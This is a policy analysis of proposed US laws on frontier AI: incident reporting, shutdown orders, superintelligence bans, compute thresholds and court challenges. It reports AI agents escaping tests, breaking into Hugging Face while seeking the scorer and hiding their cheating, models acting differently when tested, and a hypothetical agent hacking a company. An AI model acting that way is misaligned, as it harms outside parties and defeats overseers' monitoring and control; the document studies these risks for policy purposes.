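Under the FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had happened. Four kinds of event count:

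- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The report would go to the under secretary, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive it. If the incident threatened death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Anyone else could report an incident too, which would help if a company's staff or the victim of a break-in noticed it first.

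Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act counts a loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. But it doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could argue that an agent was never out of control if it broke out of a test but stopped when told to.

The bill doesn't specifically require developers to report recursive self-improvement. The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use might reveal it, but only large developers would have to send them. A policy framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, would go further and make developers promptly report "unsafe recursive self-improvement", dangerous hacking capabilities and failures of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Congress would need to define "unsafe" carefully,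 because Anthropic and OpenAI already use AI for much of their programming, and a duty to report every instance would leave officials with too many routine reports. The same law firm describes a milder bill by Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, under which reporting AI flaws would be voluntary.

### The commerce secretary's emergency order

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover training and internal use as well as release. The secretary could also issue a narrower order that bans one use, cuts off one group of users, or allows work to continue only under specified safeguards. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs.

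The secretary would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary judgment that the risk exists. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this if the danger was too immediate. The order would last up to 45 days, and the developer would have the first 10 days to request a hearing inside the Commerce Department. The secretary would have to show adequate evidence at the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request.

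To restrict the model for longer, the secretary would have to issue a final order while the provisional one was still in force, with a written finding that gave facts and reasons. The final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it without limit by making a new finding each time. The developer could challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside as arbitrary or unlawful.

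No court could review the provisional order before then, except on constitutional grounds. A model could therefore be off the market for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. That is more than twice as long as the June directive against Anthropic lasted. In other ways the developer would be better off than Anthropic was. It would learn the basis for the order, Congress would receive a copy within three days, and the secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. But the bill requires only final orders to be published, so customers might not learn why a model had become unavailable.

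The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, even if other laws would allow it. A letter like Howard Lutnick's to Anthropic would be unenforceable if it cited that risk as its reason. An official could try to get around this by citing a different reason, such as the need to keep a model away from Chinese intelligence.

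### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act covers fewer companies. It applies only to a company that operates an AI system whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, offers that system to others, and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. If renting an Nvidia H100 costs $3 an hour, $100 million buys about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The number of operations needed to reach $100 million rises automatically as computing gets cheaper, though the homeland security secretary would update the definitions every year.

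Covered companies would have to be technically able to stop a model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. According to a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, no law now guarantees that they can. Meeting this requirement is mostly a matter of preparation when a model runs on the company's own servers, but it is nearly impossible for an open-weight model once people have downloaded copies.

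This bill allows an order only after an incident has happened. Qualifying incidents include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A "loss-of-control scenario" also counts, which the bill defines broadly as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this definition could include a customer-service agent that gives out refunds to get better ratings.

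This trigger is broad, but the order must be proportionate. Under the bill, the secretary must consider requiring companies to prepare graduated responses, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, or switching customers to an earlier version. The last option matters if a hospital or an electricity company depends on the model, since a sudden shutdown could do harm.

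The company would have to preserve the weights and logs, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify its compliance through an audit, an inspection or other technical checks. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent step.

A company that objects would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. It would reach a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the bill sets no end date for the order.

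The bill's list of things an official can stop includes running a model but not training one. The secretary could still interrupt some training, because reinforcement learning involves running the model over and over.

### An escape, step by step

Suppose a very large developer tests an agent's hacking skills on a Monday. The agent gets out of the test environment, breaks into a software company and copies some files. The developer finds out at noon on Wednesday. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs $5 million.

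Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have until noon on Saturday to report a loss of control to the under secretary, and would have to mention that the incident involved internal use. The software company could also report the incident but would not have to. If the developer's verifier concluded from the escape that its last favourable assessment no longer held, it would have a week to send a new report.

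The commerce secretary could not issue an order over the $5 million. He would need evidence that the model might cause a far larger disaster, such as logs showing that it had also tried to get into a power grid's controls. With that evidence, he could act on Wednesday afternoon, before any report arrived. He could halt the model's training, stop the developer's engineers from using it, or allow further tests only on machines with no internet connection. If the developer had already paused and fixed the fault, the secretary might have no grounds for an order.

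Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the developer would have 15 days to report, and the size of the damage might not matter. The main dispute would be over an exception for anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The developer would say the whole episode was part of a test. The government would answer that the bill describes red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the agent had left. The government has the better argument on red-teaming, but the bill never defines "other structured testing".

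The developer would have two more defences. It could say that the agent was pursuing its assigned goal of scoring well on the test and merely chose a bad method. That defence would get some support from METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents mostly seemed to be looking for information about the scorer. The bill is also unclear about whether it covers a model that has never been offered to customers, so the developer could argue that it does not.

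If the government won on all three points, the homeland security secretary could order the developer to stop running the model or to disable its hacking abilities, and could send inspectors to check. But a bill introduced days after OpenAI's disclosure should be clearer about whether it covers that kind of event. Congress could remove most of the doubt by stating that a test ends when the agent leaves the test environment and that the bill covers unreleased models.

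### Would an order come in time?

Critics of emergency powers worry that officials will act too late. Once somebody has stolen a model's weights, an order to the developer can't bring them back. A model might also hide a dangerous tendency until its developer has used it to build the next model, and officials would see no emergency before then.

The FRONTIER Act's trigger is an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". A risk can meet this definition even if the disaster itself is months away. A secretary could argue that a model that keeps escaping from tests already poses such a risk. A developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost meaningless, and a court might agree.

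Dario Amodei wants the government to step in earlier. On 30 November he proposed compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. He also proposed independent tests, with the government able to block models that fail, and suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thinks even this is too weak and wants a ban. A waiting period would give testers time to find hidden problems that an emergency power would miss, but it would also slow every developer, including those whose models turn out to be harmless.

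### Who pays the verifiers, and who judges their work?

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities similarly chose and paid the credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to securities that then collapsed. Verifiers could have an even stronger incentive to please their clients, because about five companies would be required to hire one and losing a single client could mean losing a fifth of the market.

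The bill would require verifiers to disclose their funding and prove their independence, and the developer could not edit a report before the government saw it. A verifier that approved an unsafe model would risk losing its licence. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the system uses specialists' greater expertise and capacity, and competition between them. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed this approach to verification and so has a stake in its success, also supports the bill.

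These protections would work better if developers could not pick their verifier. The under secretary could assign one to each company and pay it from a levy on the industry. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has instead proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, lead the testing.

Either approach needs public officials who understand frontier models, but CAISSI, the federal centre that tests them, is small and has no permanent leader. The July bill funds the new under secretary's office only through fees that cover the cost of registering developers. Yet the office would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law, license the verifiers and review every developer's incident reports.

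Supporters can reasonably reply that the office could stay small for routine assessments, because private verifiers would do most of the technical work. In an emergency, though, the commerce secretary would have to decide whether a verifier's warning justified stopping a project worth billions. One clause requires the secretary to carry out a technical assessment before making a finding for a final order, but only if the department has already published methods for one. The department could therefore avoid the assessment by never publishing methods, though it would then have less evidence to show a judge.

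## How would a licence, a pause or a ban be written?

An emergency order helps only if an official spots the danger in time. Licences, pauses and bans forbid the work from the start, so each needs a description of the forbidden work that a company can apply to its own plans. The current bills mostly don't describe that work well.

### What would a developer have to prove?

Representative Greg Casar says no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own appetite for risk, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors are the obvious comparisons.

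A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration. It has to show that the design meets a published standard, using calculations, ground tests and test flights. A failure that would bring the aircraft down must be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean less than one in a billion per flight hour. They can estimate this because they know how often pumps and hinges fail and how the failures combine. Nobody can do the same for a model with a trillion weights, since researchers can't yet trace most of its behaviour to particular weights. Certification before sale would also come too late for AI. A prototype aircraft may fly before it has a certificate because a crash mostly endangers the test crew, but the AI break-ins of 2026 happened during developers' own tests and hit outsiders.

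Drug approval comes in stages. A company files its plans with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and waits 30 days for any objection before giving people a new drug. It typically tests the drug on a few dozen volunteers, then hundreds of patients, and often thousands, before asking for permission to sell it. An AI version might require a licence for the training run, then for use by a small team on isolated machines, then for use across the company, and then for release. This is probably the best template of the three, because the number of people exposed grows with the evidence. One weakness is that some AI models have detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour, which drugs can't do. Trials are also good at finding harms that affect one patient in a hundred, but they could miss a much rarer failure, and a single failure in one copy of a model might be enough to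 cause a catastrophe.

The closest parallel to a licence for a training run is the licence that a nuclear reactor's builder needs from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before construction starts. The applicant submits an analysis of how the reactor would behave in various accidents, which can be predicted from physics. An AI developer learns what its model can do mostly by training it, so before the run it could only describe its security, its monitoring and its plans for containing the result. Regulators would therefore be judging the laboratory more than the model. They would also have to decide much faster. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build two reactors in 2008 and got their licence in 2012, whereas OpenAI went from the first ChatGPT to GPT-6 Astra in less than four years.

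### A duty to take the test, but not to pass it

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut), resembles a licensing law. Anyone who develops a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release the model and would pay at least $1 million per day of violation.

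However, the bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release. The department would run classified tests, including attempts to break the model's safeguards, and give the developer a formal report, but the bill does not let it refuse a release. A developer that had taken part could release its model straight after the tests, whatever the results.

The bill also does not restrict internal deployment, because it defines "deploy" as giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody. The duty to cooperate starts before deployment, since a "developer" includes anyone who takes steps to begin a training run. The Energy Department could therefore ask for information about a model the company never meant to sell, but could not stop the company from using it internally.

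Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have wanted evidence before licensing. The energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on licensing and on monitoring AI hardware. The programme would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. That order is sensible if there are seven years to spare. If there aren't, Congress could add one sentence making release depend on the test results, though it would then have to decide what counts as passing.

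### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence, a ban on systems with certain warning signs, and a temporary pause on advanced development. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

The wording of the main definition changed in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, describes a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that could easily be modified to do so. Their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Both versions also cover AI that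 could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The change matters because a model that equals people at a broad range of tasks may already exist. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the day of the announcement, OpenAI's president said the company's new Astra model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as a human. The later wording excludes a model that only matches people, but it doesn't specify which people to compare the model with. Frontier models beat the average adult at most written exams but lose to the best specialists at plenty of real work. Nor could a laboratory directly test whether a model can disempower humanity without giving it a chance to do so.

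The ban on warning signs has a much longer reach. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill as defining a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and counts six listed examples. Reason, Roll Call and Crowell & Moring between them describe these:

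- automating AI research, or greatly accelerating it;
- getting into secured systems without authorisation;
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions;
- continuing to run when a human tries to shut it down.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company. The word "possess" would presumably cover a student who had downloaded an open-weight model that is good at hacking. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer that suspected its model had one of the traits and kept training it would risk prosecution. A criminal law this loosely worded would also be open to constitutional challenge.

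The pause has a simpler trigger. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that it covers systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that many to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. So the pause would apply to any company that wanted to train a model with as much computation as GPT-4, although Casar stresses that it would not pause all AI systems.

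The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A licensing system for advanced AI would then replace the pause. Roll Call reports that developers would submit their plans to the department before development and get its final approval before public deployment.

This gives the president a lot of discretion. An administration that supported the pause could extend it for years by writing the rules slowly, while one that opposed it could appoint a like-minded secretary, publish a few pages of weak rules and end the pause within months. Congress could limit both by specifying in the statute what the rules must contain at a minimum, and the earliest and latest dates for lifting the pause.

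### Banning self-improvement alone

Casar now also talks about a narrower "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, and he thinks it might win some Republican support. Asked on the podcast *Machine Gods* how such a ban would work, he pointed to his existing bill. But according to *Reason*, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill, is planning his own bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. As Stan (2026) wrote in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, relying on a CNBC report, it would forbid recursive self-improvement and any model that can rewrite its basic goals, or the safeguards that contain it and switch it off, without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. The agency would license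 training and deployment, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report directly to it. Developers would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. In mid-November Crowell & Moring still described the bill as planned, and only a summary had reached the press.

Khanna's proposal covers a stage that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill leaves out, when a company uses a model only to build its successor. On-site auditors can see such a model. The insurance requirement might also be useful before officials agree on a test, because insurers would have to price the risk. But they could equally refuse to insure against a catastrophe, and the requirement would then amount to a ban on release.

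Self-improvement is hard to define. Khanna told NBC that he means AI that "can train itself" without human trainers, and that nobody can build it yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. The press release for the bill he co-sponsored states that AI models can already "automate research to build smarter AI". Both can be true, because automating some of the research is much less than automating all of it. But a ban has to set a threshold somewhere between these two stages, which are years of development apart.

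### Stopping the data centres

Sanders first tried to restrict AI indirectly. His Senate bill of March 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, would halt the construction of new data centres and upgrades to existing AI data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, cites warnings from Elon Musk and Dario Amodei in support of it.

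Officials can identify and inspect a building site without having to define intelligence. But the moratorium would leave existing data centres running, and a company with 100,000 suitable chips could already train a dozen models a year at 10^26 operations each. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* adds that companies could improve their algorithms or build abroad. ControlAI campaigns for Congress to ban superintelligence directly and has no interest in defending data centres, so its objection carries some weight.

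Local voters have also opposed data centres. Landes, citing a count by Tom's Hardware, reports that about 33 of some 45 ballot measures passed in November, while Crowell & Moring puts the number passed at more than 40. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. These measures can push a project into another county and raise its cost, but they don't restrict what anyone trains in a data centre.

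### Compute, capability or activity?

A compute threshold is by far the easiest trigger to apply. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Then

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The same chips would pass the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10^25 operations in under three days, and would need more than nine months to reach 10^27. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the dates can roughly reproduce the developer's calculation.

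The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If that holds, the compute needed to match today's 10^26-operation model after t months is

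C = 10^26 × 2^(−t/8)

After two years C is about 1.25 × 10^25, which takes those 100,000 chips less than four days. After 27 months it has fallen tenfold, to 10^25. Across the range, that drop takes from about 17 months to almost four years. So a threshold that Congress fixed in the summer of 2027 might miss an equally capable model by the autumn of 2029.

Later estimates disagree on how reliable this is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests, found somewhat faster progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. If that is right, a small laboratory with a clever idea would find it harder to evade a threshold than the formula suggests, and the largest laboratories would find it easier, because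 they could shrink their training runs to stay under it.

AI may also speed up AI research. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, Reason reports. METR measured the models' capabilities, not the efficiency of training them. But if the halving time fell from eight months to four, a model that now takes the threshold amount of compute to train would take a tenth as much in a little over a year.

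A training threshold also leaves out computation done after training, which can improve a model's results. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and 88% when it used 172 times as much computation on its answers. OpenAI had not trained it more for the higher score, so the threshold would treat the two versions as the same model. Epoch AI also estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than its weaker predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training. A developer can also use fewer operations by training a small model on a large model's answers. The small model may then fall below the threshold unless the law also counts the large model's operations.

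An official could keep lowering the threshold to compensate, but the bills make that hard. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but the new definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. A better clause would let the agency lower the threshold on its own after publishing its reasons, and let Congress overrule the agency.

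A capability trigger avoids the erosion because it applies to what the model can do, however cheaply the developer built it. Trump's June order already relies on one, based on classified hacking tests. Hacking tests are fairly concrete, but there is no agreed test for whether a model exceeds humans in most domains or can deceive them. A clever model might also do badly on purpose. And because developers can't run the tests until a model exists, a capability trigger on its own can't be used to determine whether next month's training run is legal.

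If the worry is that AI will take over AI research, the law could target that activity. Companies already let models write code and run experiments. Next, a model could choose which experiments to run, and then design and start its successor's training. The phrase "greatly accelerate" probably covers the early steps, while Khanna's "train itself" probably covers only the last. A workable rule might require a named employee to approve each training run above a modest size and record which decisions the AI made. Inspectors could check that record against the company's logs, but approval would be a weak control if one employee approved 300 runs in an afternoon.

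Congress could at least pay for measurements of how much of the research AI is doing. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, have proposed a Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track this, according to Whitesides's office. The bill restricts nothing, but a ban on "greatly" accelerating research would be hard to enforce without such measurements.

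Draft treaties on superintelligence tend to combine triggers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) pairs a cap on training compute with a prohibition on research that leads towards superintelligence, because the cap alone would leave developers free to find more efficient methods. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, unauthorised development above set limits is legally presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove the developer's intent. Congress could adapt this into a civil rule that a company loses its permission to operate if it crosses the threshold without a licence. In a criminal trial, a presumption about intent would conflict with the defendant's right to make the government prove its case.

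### Which of today's systems would be covered?

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with about 5 × 10^26 operations. Some newer flagship models may have used less, but it would be surprising if the leading models of late 2026 were all below 10^26.

| Rule | What triggers it | The strongest models of late 2026 |
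|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act: compulsory testing | Training above 10^26 operations | Very probably covered |
| Sanders–Casar: pause | Training above 10^25 operations | Covered |
| Sanders–Casar: superintelligence | Exceeds humans in most domains, or could disempower humanity | Probably not covered, but open to dispute |
| Sanders–Casar: precursor traits | Any one of six traits | Covered |
| Khanna's planned bill | Recursive self-improvement, or changing its own controls | Not covered, on Khanna's own reading |
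| Data-centre moratorium | New construction and upgrades | Not covered, as it regulates buildings |

Some current models already seem to show traits that the precursor rule covers. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without permission in July, which is one such trait. Axios reports that they also tried to hide their cheating while telling one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, which closely resembles another. Reason makes the same point using the sponsors' press release, which says that current models can hack into computers and automate research. Reason treats this as a drafting flaw. Sanders and Casar might answer that current models are dangerous and the bill is meant to catch them, and their press release does have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But a model that can find a flaw in a program to fix it can usually find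 one to exploit it, and no laboratory has a reliable way to remove one skill and leave the other. Applied strictly, the rule would take the best programming models off the market.

The Risk Evaluation Act defines superintelligence as a system that works autonomously for long stretches, matches or exceeds humans across most domains, and can potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A system must meet all three tests. Today's agents arguably meet the first, and words like "potentially" and "plausibly" set a low bar for the third. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends mainly on the comparison with humans. Matching them is enough under this bill, but not under the current Sanders–Casar wording. The definition only guides what the Energy Department studies, so meeting it has no consequences for a model.

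### What would a pause cost?

The most obvious drawback is that useful things would arrive later. If a better model would have helped to find a drug in 2028, a two-year pause may mean that patients get it in 2030. Advocates reply that people could go on using the models they have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping current, safe applications. This reply works for a pause on new training, but it works badly for the Sanders–Casar bill as a whole, because the precursor rule would affect existing models too.

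Some people inside the companies would accept the delay. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks an "existential catastrophe" is the most likely outcome of the current path. Even a chance of a few per cent would justify a two-year delay that removed it. But a pause only postpones the danger unless researchers use the time to learn how to control these systems. Some of that research needs new and more capable models, so a good pause would have to make exceptions for it, and every laboratory would then describe its work as safety research to qualify for them.

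A rule's effect on competition depends on its design. At $3 an hour for a chip, the 29-day run on 100,000 chips costs about $200 million, and a company that can afford that can also afford lawyers and auditors. Waiting for a licence would be harder on newcomers. The chips cost about $7 million a day, so leaving them idle for 90 days would cost about $650 million. Google can put its chips to other work in the meantime, but a start-up with one model and one investor may not be able to. A pause would also freeze the current ranking, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep selling finished models that nobody else would be allowed to match. A high threshold would spare small companies, but the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10^25 operations costs only about $20 million to reach at the same chip price, so that pause would affect many companies besides the largest.

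A pause could also be followed by a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Suppose it stops large training runs for two years, while companies go on buying chips and improving their methods. If they double their chips each year, and the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, they will end the pause with four times the hardware and methods eight times as efficient. The first training run after the pause could then have 32 times the effective computing power of the last one before it. Advances that would otherwise have come in several steps would come in one, giving society less chance to notice problems along the way. Rivals abroad might also use the two years to catch up.

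The advocates' best answer is to pause the inputs as well. A limit on new data centres would hold down the number of chips, and restrictions on research would slow improvements in methods. The data-centre moratorium makes more sense as an addition to limits on training than as a substitute for them. Congress could also lift the pause in steps, for example by doubling the permitted size of a training run every six months, so that no developer could scale up 32-fold at once. The Sanders–Casar bill would require developers to submit their plans once the pause ended. That would give the new department a chance to spread out the rush, though it might have to handle many plans at once without ever having reviewed a model.

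## Would the courts uphold the limits?

A developer that lost a finished model to a shutdown order, or two years of growth to a pause, would almost certainly sue. It could argue that the official had no power to act, that the rule restricts free speech, or that the government took its property without a fair hearing or without paying. No court has ruled on these arguments in a case about a federal limit on frontier models. The closest case was Legion LegalTech's suit over the June export directive, which the company dropped. Lawyers therefore have to argue from older cases about power plants, encryption software and gold mines.

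### Who gave the official the power?

An agency can do only what a statute allows. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court examined an Environmental Protection Agency plan to shift electricity production from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The agency relied on its power to set standards based on the "best system of emission reduction". The Court held that this phrase was not clear enough, because an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it restructures a large part of the economy. Lawyers call this requirement the major questions doctrine. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to licences for AI models, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They want the government to restrict dangerous AI, so they have no motive to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

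*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) further weakened agencies' position in court. Until then, judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. Now they decide for themselves what the statute means, and give the agency's view weight only if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would do badly on consistency because it went against the Commerce Department's earlier advice on cloud software.

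These two rulings threaten executive orders most. A president who tried to license training runs under the Defense Production Act would be claiming a huge power under a statute about supplies. The government could answer that the major questions doctrine does not apply to national security cases, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in 2025. But the government lost the tariff case of February 2026, which also involved foreign affairs.

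A clear statute would resolve most of these legal doubts. Judges blocked President Trump's 2020 ban on TikTok, which relied on emergency powers. But when Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025. If Congress wrote that an official may license training runs, a developer could no longer argue that Congress had never considered such licensing. Congress could also leave the technical definitions to an agency, as long as it gave the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has applied that test leniently for decades, most recently in a 2025 case about telephone subsidies. A ban written into the statute itself would barely raise the delegation issue, because Congress would have made the choice.

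Even if Congress passed a statute, judges would check how officials used the power it granted. If the commerce secretary issued an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, a judge would decide what "imminent" means without deferring to the secretary. An agency that licensed models would have to explain its standards and support them with evidence, or a court could throw them out as "arbitrary and capricious".

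Issuing a rule can take up to eight months, not counting drafting. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days of White House review for the proposed rule, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and up to 90 more days of review for the final version. A test of dangerous abilities could be out of date by then. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from both the White House review and the comment period. This would be faster, but public comments also help an agency find its mistakes before a judge does. Congress could instead let the rules take effect at once and require the agency to take comments afterwards.

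### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. How far it protects AI depends on whether a rule restricts source code, weights, outputs or the act of training.

Source code has the best claim to First Amendment protection. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an arms-export licence. Federal judges in California sided with him, because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. The appeals court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so that opinion is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that source code is protected, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. Mark and Scher conclude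 that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, since people write, read and teach them.

They think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, because nobody discusses a trillion numbers one by one and the numbers serve as instructions for a machine. A critic could reply that researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and that a language model's whole function is to produce language.

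*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives developers a stronger argument. The Supreme Court's majority reasoned that a social media company makes expressive choices when it selects and orders posts under its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. A developer also makes such choices when it trains a model to refuse some requests and answer others in a certain tone, and the weights contain the result. This argument would protect the views a model expresses and its tone better than its ability to hack into a bank. The Court also left open how its reasoning applies to AI. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, doubted whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves the decisions to an AI system.

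Even if a court found that weights are speech, the government could still cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The law in that case targeted what the program did, regardless of any ideas it expressed. A rule against publishing the weights of a model that can write cyberweapons would similarly target what the model can do. Judges call such rules content-neutral and apply "intermediate scrutiny", which requires the rule to serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

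Model outputs look the most like speech, and Mark and Scher expect courts to treat them as the speech of the person who used the model. Readers also have a right to receive speech, which the Supreme Court has applied even to foreign propaganda. Peter Salib, a law professor they cite, disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's words were speech.

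A rule that stops a model from explaining how to make a bioweapon depends on what the answer says, so judges might apply "strict scrutiny". The government would then have to prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test, but a ban on helping designated terrorist groups did. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the ban even for lessons in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher, writing in 2025, think this reasoning would cover models that help make biological weapons, but that some judges may find the risk of losing control of a model too abstract. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, so government lawyers could now show a judge the logs of a real case, although nobody was hurt in it.

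Laws against political deepfakes have done badly under these tests. Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says* (2026) reports that a judge struck down Hawaii's law in January because it discriminated by content and speaker. In September Judge Susan Watters ruled against Montana's law because it treated equally deceptive images differently depending on whether they attacked or promoted a candidate, according to the Idaho State Journal's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. A law that limited training compute or a model's hacking ability would be much safer from such challenges, since neither limit depends on a political opinion. Watters's ruling protects only the campaigners who sued, because the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to stop blocking laws for everyone. If a developer won an early injunction against a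 federal ban, the ban might therefore still apply to its competitors.

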